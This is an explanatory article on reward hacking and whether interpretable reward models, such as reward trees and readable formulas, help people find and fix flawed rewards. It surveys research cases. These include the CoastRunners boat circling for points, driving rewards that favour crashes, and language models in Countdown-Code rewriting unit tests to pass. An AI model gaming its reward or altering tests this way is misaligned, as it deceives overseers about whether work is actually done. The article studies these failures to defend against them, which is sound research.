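# Interpretable reward models as a defence against reward hacking

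## Reward hacking, preference learning and what an explanation could add

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy chooses actions or writes answers, a reward function scores each result, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The true objective is what the designers want, such as a robot arm that feeds a patient or a chatbot that answers correctly. Designers can seldom write it down in full, so they train the policy on a proxy reward that approximates it. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that placed itself between a camera and the object it should have grasped, which caused the model scoring its grasps to reward it wrongly.

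That scoring model was a reward model, a reward function that an algorithm learns from data. Programmers used to write reward functions by hand. Most reward models are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights what it rewards. Some researchers therefore build reward models that people can read, such as a decision tree, a set of rules, a rubric of weighted written criteria or a short weighted list of named attributes. They hope that a person who can see what a model rewards will find its faults, ideally before a policy exploits them.

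### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference learning fits a reward function to judgements of which of two behaviours is better. People usually find such a judgement easier to give than a numerical score or a demonstration. The standard link between judgements and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a general treatment of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers behaviour B to behaviour A as

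$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp(r(B))}{\exp(r(A)) + \exp(r(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(B) - r(A)))}$$

where r(A) is the total reward of A, summed over its steps if it has several. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. To fit the reward, an algorithm adjusts its parameters until the product of these probabilities over all the labelled pairs is as large as it can make it. Researchers then commonly check the result on pairs they held back, counting how often the reward ranks the two behaviours as the labeller did.

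Suppose that preference learning on a question-answering task produces a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.01 for every word. A correct answer of 200 words scores 1 + 2 = 3, and a wrong answer of 100 words scores 0 + 1 = 1. The gap is 2, so the model correctly predicts, with probability 0.88, that people prefer the correct answer. But a wrong answer of 1,000 words scores 0 + 10 = 10. That is 7 more than the correct answer, so the model wrongly predicts, with probability 0.999, that people prefer the long wrong answer.

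Anyone who reads the formula can predict this, because the word term has no upper limit and 100 extra words add as much reward as a correct answer. The reward's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. When one answer in a pair is correct and the other is wrong, the reward ranks them properly as long as the wrong answer is less than 100 words longer. If the labelled data contain no wrong answers padded beyond that, the reward ranks every such pair correctly, including the held-out pairs, because they come from the same source. A neural network that had learned the same function would have the same accuracy and the same fault, but a reader couldn't find the fault by looking at its weights.

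### Right on the data, wrong in use

A learned reward might come to include a bonus for extra words if the people who wrote correct answers also tended to explain their working. The preferred answers would then be longer, even though length was not the reason they were preferred. A reward model that rewards a feature like this shows causal confusion, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes as dependence on spurious correlations in the training data.

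In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect in three simulated robot tasks. They trained a neural reward model on 52,326 labelled pairs generated from a known true reward, and gave it every input it needed to recover that reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

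| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding a patient | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching an itch | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded run brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model learned the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance between them, and the two were correlated in the recorded runs. The signed difference gives a spoon behind the patient's head a better score than a spoon at the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon in that direction. The learned reward gave this policy 277 points and the policy that fed the patient properly 124, so poor optimisation did not cause the failure. Tien and colleagues use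 the term "reward misidentification" for the combination of low test error and a bad policy.

Those failures were easy to see, but a policy trained on a wrong reward can also behave well under training conditions. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, call this silent misalignment. Their simplest case is a cart that must balance a pole without leaving its track. In the training data the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge, so the learned reward depended on the pole's angle and hardly at all on the cart's position. A policy trained on this reward balanced the pole and stayed on the track, so its behaviour didn't show that the reward was wrong.

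Good behaviour from a policy is thus weak evidence that its reward is sound. In ordinary preference learning, the policy and the reward model develop together, as labellers compare samples of the policy's behaviour and the reward model learns from the comparisons. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In a simulated running task, the more training the original policy had received between rounds of labelling, the better it ran and the worse the new policy ran. They attribute this to the skilled policy generating mostly good runs for comparison, which teaches the reward model little about how to score the clumsy behaviour that any new policy starts with. Retraining of this kind can expose a fault that the original policy's behaviour hides, but it requires another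 training run, whereas reading an interpretable reward model might expose the fault without one.

### A formal definition

Skalse and colleagues define hacking by way of two rewards and a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the reward that policy π earns on average under the first reward function and J₂(π) for what it earns under the second. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

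$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The definition requires that a move from π to π′ raise the proxy, J₁, and lower the true reward, J₂. The word-count reward meets this definition. If π always writes correct answers of 200 words and π′ always writes wrong answers of 1,000 words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy from 3 to 10 and reduces the number of correct answers to zero.

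Readable rewards are usually simple, and a simple proxy can be hackable even if everything it mentions is good. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot cleans a fixed list of rooms, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Omitting the kitchen is harmless here only because it is worth no more than either of the rooms the proxy includes.

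Even that safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first robot has the higher proxy reward, 1 against 0.9, but the second has the higher true reward, 1.9 against 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-constant true reward only if both rank all policies in the same order.

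The core of the argument is short. If two such rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A biased coin, flipped once at the start to choose between these two, yields a policy for every value in between. Now take any other policy. One bias of the coin matches its proxy value, and one matches its true value. If the two biases differ, a coin halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable after all. The biases must therefore agree for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies alike. (The coin requires a policy with a memory. A longer proof covers policies without one, and it still goes through if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies count.)

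If a proxy leaves out any part of the true objective, or treats two outcomes that differ as equal, some policy can almost always raise the proxy at the objective's expense. The theorem doesn't depend on how the reward is written down, so it applies to readable rewards too. Its practical force is more limited than it sounds. Non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never reach the policies that would hack it. A reasonable standard for a readable reward is that it does less damage than an unreadable one under the same amount of training.

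### Transparent rewards and post hoc explanations

There are two ways to explain a reward. One is to use a transparent reward, whose form lets a person trace a score to a few stated conditions. A reward tree, for example, sends each step of behaviour down a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf with a fixed reward. The other is to train an opaque model and then produce a post hoc explanation of it.

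Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the classic argument against relying on post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary, so any real explanation must be wrong on some inputs, and its reader does not know which. An explanation can also match the black box's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's outputs, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which correlate with race and which most such scores use. The same mistake with a reward model would lead an engineer to try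 to remove a length bonus when the model was actually giving higher rewards for bullet points.

Post hoc explanation is nonetheless the only option for a team that wants to keep its existing neural reward model. Tien and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each input pushes the reward up or down. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) compares a run of behaviour with an altered run that earns a different reward. Its explanations were informative but did not give a perfect understanding of the reward, and it left a study with human users to future work. *IR3* (2026) works less directly, reconstructing a reward from a trained language model's answers and then splitting that reconstruction, rather than the original reward, into sparse features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likens such auditing to forensic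 work on a frozen model, where the auditor can use far more computing power than live monitoring allows.

The line between the two kinds is not sharp. Rudin herself describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and a rubric falls somewhere along it. Anyone can read the criteria, but a language model (the verifier) usually decides whether an answer meets them, and that decision is as opaque as any other the model makes.

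### Four claims and the test each needs

An explanation of a reward model might reveal a flaw before anyone trains a policy, show why a failure happened afterwards, or make the flaw easier to repair. A reward model in a readable form might also be harder to exploit. Each of these possible benefits needs its own comparison, because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

A test of whether a transparent reward reveals a flaw before training needs readers who do not know what the flaw is, or whether there is one. If a researcher plants a flaw and then points to it in the tree, this shows only that someone who knows where to look can see it. Half the readers should get a transparent reward and half an opaque one with the usual tools. Both rewards should come from the same preference data and reach similar accuracy, so that both groups have the same flaw to find. Some of the rewards should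 be sound, so that the test also measures false alarms.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals, such as a text tag or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. No explanation method helped participants who did not know about the possible signals. Only one method helped those who did, and only when the signals were visible. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect spurious correlations, and argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown ones.

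Making a reward model transparent does not obviously solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them. In the first experiment, those who saw a formula with few terms were better at guessing what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large errors on unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. This gap almost disappeared when the experimenters flagged the unusual apartments, which suggests that the formula had taken up people's attention. The participants were laypeople correcting single predictions, which is a somewhat different task from finding a bad rule.

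*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study that comes closer to that job. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two readable reward functions for a simple grid game. They saw the formulas, a description of the game and an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. With this information, 65% of the time they picked the reward that trained better policies, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of the runs agreed with the expert's, they were right 93% of the time. The word-count reward above is about the easiest such case possible.

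Explaining a failure afterwards is easier because investigators already know that something went wrong and roughly what it looked like. Two groups of investigators would study the same kind of failure, produced with the same preference data and equal training. One group would have a transparent reward and the other an opaque one. A third group would see only the behaviour, since people can sometimes guess the cause from that alone. For example, they might watch a video of a spinning robot arm and suspect that the reward favours speed. Each group would name a cause, and the experimenters would check it by removing that cause and training again.

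Tien and colleagues came close to such a check. Their reaching robot folded its arm and spun, and the saliency map showed a slight positive reward for joint velocity. Performance improved drastically when they removed the irrelevant inputs, including joint velocity. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because the fault was in how its reward used a relevant input. An explanation that only identifies which inputs matter would not have revealed that fault.

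A test of whether explanations make repair easier would give every participant the same flawed reward and the same budget of labels or minutes, but show the explanation to only some of them. It would then measure performance on the true objective after retraining, including on whatever the old reward got right. A transparent reward, unlike a network, can also be edited by hand, for example by deleting its word bonus. The test should compare the effort of such editing with that of collecting more preferences for the network.

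Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested part of this with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. The reward was a weighted sum of four named features, one of which the earlier demonstrations had neglected. Participants gave new demonstrations after receiving a sentence that named the neglected feature, after watching the robot act on its current reward, or with no guidance. Naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.016 and 0.018. The gain is small, and it reflects both the explanation and a learning rule that gave the new demonstrations extra weight on the named feature. The explanations were always correct by design, so the experiment did not test the effect of a mistaken one.

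The claim that interpretable rewards are harder to exploit can be tested without anyone reading them. The test would train policies on a transparent and an opaque reward, using the same algorithm and the same amount of optimisation, and compare the policies on the true objective. The two rewards should be learned from the same preferences and have similar accuracy. Similar accuracy seems attainable at least in simulated control, where *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) reports that trees of about 20 leaves perform close to neural networks. Equal optimisation is harder to arrange. On two Atari games, Kalra and Brown's trees trained weaker policies than a neural reward did, by interquartile mean, and a policy that has barely learned to raise its reward has had little chance to hack it. The comparison should therefore track the true objective throughout training, since it often rises with the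 learned reward before collapsing. It should also include policies trained from scratch and unfamiliar conditions, which would expose faults that had gone unnoticed.

There is some reason to expect a difference. Suppose a tree replaces the 0.01 per word with a flat bonus of 0.5 for any answer over 150 words. The reward still encourages padding, but padding can no longer make a wrong answer outscore a correct one, because a wrong answer scores at most 0.5 and a correct one at least 1. However, a coarse reward gives many different answers the same score, so training on it does not steer the policy away from the worst of them.

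## Hand-written reward functions: readable and still exploited

Hand-written reward functions are as readable as rewards can be, because their designers chose every term and weight. Policies still hack them fairly often, so reading a reward is not enough to predict how a policy will exploit it.

### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy that researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim and included the game in an internal benchmark. The policy found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they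 reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet the policy scored on average 20% more than human players.

The researchers knew the scoring rule, which fits in one sentence, but whether circling scores higher than racing depends on facts that aren't in the rule. Suppose a full race takes 100 seconds and hits 40 targets, while a circle that hits three targets takes 7 seconds. Fourteen circles take 98 seconds and hit 42 targets, so circling scores higher. If the targets took 10 seconds to reappear, there would be time for only ten circles, which would hit 30 targets, and racing would score higher.

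DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward that a policy collects on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a value Φ to every state and pays the change in value at each step. Without discounting of later rewards, the payment for moving from state s to state s′ is

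$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A boat that is rewarded for progress and penalised equally for reversing it earns nothing overall by circling back to its starting state, but targets that reappear give it more reward on every lap. Someone who knows this can check whether a policy could collect any term of a reward function repeatedly.

### Nineteen papers on driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, show how many flaws people can find by reading reward functions. They devised eight checks and applied them to 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies, 10 of which they examined in detail. Their simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. People would choose the parked car without hesitation. The calculation was possible for nine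 of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 for every metre of progress along the route and 0.05 for every km/h the car gains in speed. It deducts 2 when the car moves fully onto the sidewalk and another 2 when it moves fully into the other lane. When a collision destroys the car, it deducts 0.00002, which is the reward for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre along the route. Deductions for partial overlap or damage are proportionally smaller. A parked car earns 0. A car that covers 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h and is then destroyed in a collision in the other lane earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501.

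Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the other rewards, filling in details such as the length of the route where necessary. These are five of the nine:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
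| Town driving with a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the intersection reward ranks the crash last, and it fails a further check on how much risk it tolerates. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1 - p)$$

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving over parking as long as the car completes slightly more than five crossings per collision. The most cautious of the nine rewards would approve a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

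Knox and colleagues found all of this without a trained policy, which is good evidence that a readable reward can reveal a flaw before training. They needed more than the printed formulas, though. For example, the roundabout reward gives a parked car −50 only because it subtracts 0.1 per step and the time limit is 500 steps. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discounting, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the other papers' authors.

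The rankings are also a weaker guide to a policy's behaviour than they may seem. In every row of the table, completing the trip earns the most, so a policy that drives perfectly would complete it. The fault matters when the policy drives badly, because the first four rewards then encourage it to keep driving instead of stopping. A possible argument for small crash penalties is that a policy facing a large one early in training might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually as the policy improves.

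Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping rewards, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty usually encourages sensible driving, but it also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In one racing paper, a reward for staying in the centre of the track reportedly kept the car from taking the best line through bends.

Knox and colleagues count this last case as a loophole, and their check for loopholes starts from bad behaviour a trained policy has already shown. The investigator alters the recorded drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then calculates the reward for both versions. If the original drive earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. This is a good way to explain a failure after it has appeared, but it can't warn of one beforehand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers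 driving, calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward unintentionally encourages undesired behaviour in a domain this complex.

### Designing rewards by trial and error

Many published rewards had such plain faults even though reading can expose them, perhaps partly because of how people design rewards. Knox and colleagues learned from the researchers behind eight of the papers that they had all written a formula, trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the formula until the policy was satisfactory. Knox and colleagues suspect that this trial and error catches the most blatant loopholes, since they found none in the driving papers. But it tests the reward with only one training algorithm, for a limited training time, in the situations the designer happened to try.

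In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions that imitated their usual work. They found evidence that the experts overfitted their rewards to the test conditions. The experts also tended to judge each combination of state and action separately, by how good it was compared with the others. But a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, so judgements that are sensible individually can together specify the wrong task.

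A delivery robot might earn 1 for each step it spends beside the customer's door and 10 for handing over the parcel, which ends the task. With 50 steps left, it earns 50 by waiting at the door and 10 by delivering. The designer can read both terms and still miss this, because each looks reasonable and the mistake only shows when the rewards are added up over many steps. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote their own rewards, so unfamiliarity with the terms can't explain their errors.

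Language models now also write reward code, and some of it has similar faults. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested rewards generated by two systems, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. With 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's, policies earned high reward while failing the task. Rewards that taught the policy almost nothing were more common, at 21.2% for Eureka and 12.6% for URDP. Both systems were baselines for a competing method, so either might be able to achieve lower rates.

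### The same reward with a more capable policy

A designer who has seen how one policy responds to a reward may still mispredict how another will respond. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy gave some goal the wrong weight, replaced it with a different measure, or measured it in only part of the environment. The researchers trained neural-network policies of different sizes on each proxy, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger policies tended to earn more proxy reward, but on five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. On four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly because policies above a certain size behaved differently.

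In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small policies let cars merge from an on-ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped the merging cars altogether, which can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the merging car travels at 20 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 28, the average speed is 27.6. If it stands still and the others keep to 30, the average is 28.6, but the car on the ramp can't complete its commute. High speed and short commutes sound like the same goal, and someone reading the reward function would have to think of blocking the ramp to notice the difference.

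Reading a reward function can also raise false alarms. Pan and colleagues knew that all nine proxies were flawed, but on four of them larger policies did not lower the true reward. One of the four rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. More capable policies shot less but survived longer and gained points by passing checkpoints. Some policies did exploit a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, and nobody could have found that bug by reading the reward formula. Another of the four proxies penalised jerky movement too lightly, and the true reward did fall when Pan and colleagues trained the policy for longer instead of enlarging it.

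Designers also can't assume a proxy is safe because it usually rises with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found hacking even where the two had a clear positive correlation across a policy's runs. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with a trusted policy's. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

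### Language models that rewrite the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on a reward even simpler than the driving formulas. A model receives a few numbers and must combine them, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The puzzle is in one file and the test in another, and the model returns edited versions of both. It earns 1 if the test passes and 0 if not, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. It can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the puzzle to one it can solve, or by rewriting the test so that every answer passes. The paper used the true reward, which checks the answer against the original puzzle, only to measure cheating.

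Only two of eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their first training on the task. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the models preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, cheated in 96.3% of its answers after this training and reinforcement learning, nearly always by rewriting the test. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. When they removed the cheating solutions from the preliminary data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated either, and its true reward reached about 0.78.

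Khalifa and colleagues deliberately built both ways of cheating into the two files, where a careful reader could find them. Rewriting the test always earns full marks, so it is among the best policies for all of these models. Whether training led to this behaviour depended on the model and what it had seen beforehand. Reading the reward function would have revealed the danger, but not which training runs would go wrong.

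Khalifa and colleagues also tried to repair the reward by cutting it from 1 to 1 − p for passes obtained by cheating, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model's true reward continued to improve. Written instructions not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating faster, but the stricter version also drove the true reward to zero. The penalties also had some effect on unfamiliar programming problems from HumanEval, where the share of passing answers obtained by cheating fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty increased.

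Even with the largest penalty, the repaired formula still has a visible gap: cheating earns 0.25 and an honest failure earns 0, so a model that can't solve a puzzle does better by cheating. The penalty works anyway, perhaps because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above their average. If four of eight answers solve an easy puzzle and four cheat, the average is 0.625 and the algorithm discourages the cheats. If seven answers to a hard puzzle fail honestly and one cheats, the average is about 0.03 and the algorithm encourages the cheat.

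The penalty also requires a way to recognise cheating. That was easy here because every cheat changed a file, which a simple comparison could detect. The same check wouldn't catch a chatbot that pads its answers, because padding doesn't change any files.

### From a formula to a behaviour

A reward function scores each step or outcome. To know which behaviour maximises it, a person must also know how the environment responds, what the policy can do and how long it has, and must then search through the possible behaviours. Designers use reinforcement learning for this search because they can't do it in their heads.

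*Expectation Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a policy may not do what its user expected from a reward. The user may have incorrect beliefs about the policy, or may fail to work out what follows from correct ones. A designer who doesn't know that the boat's targets reappear needs to be told this, but one who knows it and hasn't thought of circling needs to see examples of high-scoring behaviour, which an annotated formula would not provide.

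Choosing the examples is difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method for picking driving scenarios to test a proposed reward. With a simulated designer, it led to better rewards than picking scenarios at random or picking those that looked hardest. One useful scenario was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward caused the car to crash. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead changes how the policy uses the reward. Its method treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and plans cautiously in new situations.

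How well people understand a reward may also depend on how it is explained. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed an experiment on this, and Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanation techniques in scenarios of varying complexity. Complexity matters because an explanation that works for a reward with two terms may fail for one with ten. For defending against hacking, the best explanation is the one that most helps people predict what a policy will learn, which need not be the one that helps them recall the terms and weights.

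Such predictions seem hard even in small environments, judging by the practitioners who chose between readable rewards for a grid game. The agreement score helped them, but Muslimani and colleagues warn that it may mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes. The score also covers only recorded behaviour, and nobody at OpenAI would have had a recording of what the boat did in the lagoon.

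It is easier to see how a policy would exploit the word-count reward than any of these, because the exploit barely depends on the environment. A language model can always add another word, and each word adds the same reward however many came before. The boat's targets also give a fixed reward, but their value to a policy depends on where they are and how soon they reappear.

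## Reward trees grown from preferences

An algorithm, rather than the designers, chooses the conditions in a reward tree and their values by fitting them to people's comparisons, so the designers must read the finished tree to find out what it rewards. Bewley and Lecue (2022) describe such an algorithm in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* and test it on four simulated control tasks. Several of their trees rewarded the wrong thing and the policies exploited them, so the study gives some idea of how useful it is to be able to read a reward that fails.

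### Building the tree

A labeller watches two trajectories side by side, each a recording of one complete attempt at the task. The labeller rates from 0 to 10 how strongly they prefer one to the other. The algorithm then converts the rating into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

The algorithm first gives each trajectory a single score. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability of a preference, as the Bradley-Terry model does, but uses the bell curve from an older model by Louis Thurstone. A probability of 0.9 then corresponds to a gap of 1.28, and 0.5 to no gap. The algorithm uses least squares to find the scores whose gaps best fit the labels. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.9, no three scores can all be 1.28 apart, so the best fit is 0.85, 0 and −0.85. Bewley and Lecue also tried the Bradley-Terry model, but found that one mistaken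 label often reordered the trajectories dramatically.

Next, the algorithm shares each score over the trajectory's time steps. Labellers judge whole trajectories, so their labels don't reveal which steps made one better, and the algorithm assumes that every step contributed equally. Let T be the number of steps in a trajectory, μᵢ the score of trajectory i, and Nₓᵢ the number of steps it spent in leaf x. The reward of leaf x is

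$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i \frac{N_{xi}}{T}\,\mu_i}{\sum_i N_{xi}}$$

The numerator adds up the part of each score that falls to the leaf, and the denominator counts the steps spent there. Take two trajectories of 10 steps, with scores of 10 and 0, that spend 6 and 2 steps in a leaf. Its reward is

$$r_x = \frac{0.6 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0}{6 + 2} = 0.75$$

This is an average of the two trajectories' scores per step, 1 and 0, with three times as much weight on the first.

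The tree begins as a single leaf and grows by splitting. A split divides a leaf in two by asking whether one measurement, such as height, reaches some threshold. The algorithm tries every measurement and every threshold that occurs in the labelled data, and makes the split that most reduces the total squared error. For each step in a leaf, the error is the difference between the leaf's reward and the score per step of the trajectory the step came from. For the leaf above, the squared errors add up to

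$$6\,(1 - 0.75)^2 + 2\,(0 - 0.75)^2 = 1.5$$

If the vehicle moved more slowly in the six steps of the first trajectory than in the two steps of the second, a split on speed would produce one leaf with a value of 1 and another with a value of 0, leaving no error.

When the tree has 100 leaves, the algorithm undoes the splits one at a time, starting with the latest. At each size, it measures how badly the tree fits the original comparisons and adds a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. It then keeps the size with the lowest total. Bewley and Lecue used the same penalty for all four tasks but found that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to it. A tree may therefore lack a condition that mattered to the labellers because of the penalty chosen.

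Labelling can also alternate with training, as in ordinary preference learning. The algorithm mostly selects trajectories for labelling that could have high scores given its uncertainty, partly so that the labels correct inflated scores. This is a modest safeguard against reward hacking, because a policy that exploits a fault in the reward produces overrated trajectories.

### Credit for passing through

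Sharing a score equally over the steps also rewards states that good trajectories only pass through. Suppose the leaf worth 0.75 is a corridor. The first trajectory spends 6 steps in it and 4 at the goal, while the second spends 2 steps in it and 8 somewhere useless. The goal is then worth 1 per step and the useless area 0. A policy that waits in the corridor for all 10 steps earns 7.5, close to the successful trajectory's 8.5, although the labeller cares only about the goal. If the second trajectory had never entered the corridor, the corridor would also be worth 1, and waiting there would earn as much as reaching the goal.

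In FoodLava, one of Bewley and Lecue's tasks, a small disc must get through a maze, avoiding lava, to reach food in the top right corner. They asked 62 people to compare recorded attempts. Most of the attempts that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food, and the resulting tree rewarded the entire top third, about eight times the size of the food area. The trained policy got through most of the maze and then had no incentive to go on to the food. This is a form of the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues produced in neural rewards.

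Solving for all the leaf rewards together could in principle distinguish a corridor from a goal, if trajectories spend varying amounts of time in each. Bewley and Lecue tried this method, which is less crude than equal sharing, but abandoned it because it was less stable. It gave extreme rewards to leaves that only especially good or bad trajectories had visited, even for a single step.

### A lander rewarded for being low

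LunarLander is a standard test task in which a craft must land gently on a pad. It comes with a hand-written reward that deducts 100 for a crash. Bewley and Lecue treated this reward as the true objective and did not use it to fit the tree. One of them made all of the roughly 600 comparisons while the policy trained, which took about an hour.

For the first 100 attempts, the algorithm kept revising the tree as comparisons arrived. The researchers then fixed the tree and trained the policy on it for another 100 attempts. The learned reward stayed high, but the true reward gradually fell.

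To find out why, they plotted the tree's leaves as coloured rectangles on a chart of the craft's height and vertical speed, and drew the policy's last trajectories on top. The high-reward leaf covered heights near zero at any vertical speed, so the policy collected the reward for being low without slowing down first. Its trajectories entered the leaf while the craft was still falling fast, which the simulator counted as a crash.

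Most people who watched the craft hit the ground would probably suspect that the reward neglected speed. The plot greatly strengthens that suspicion by ruling out other causes, such as a leaf that rewards falling fast. But nobody compared investigators who had the plot with those who had only the videos, so the experiment can't show how much the tree helped.

The tree could also have served as a warning, because it was complete before the last 100 attempts and anyone who read it then could have noticed that its high-reward leaf had no speed condition. In Bewley and Lecue's account, the first sign of trouble was the falling true reward, but designers who need preference learning usually have no true reward to monitor. Kalra and Brown later used differentiable trees to look for flaws at this earlier stage.

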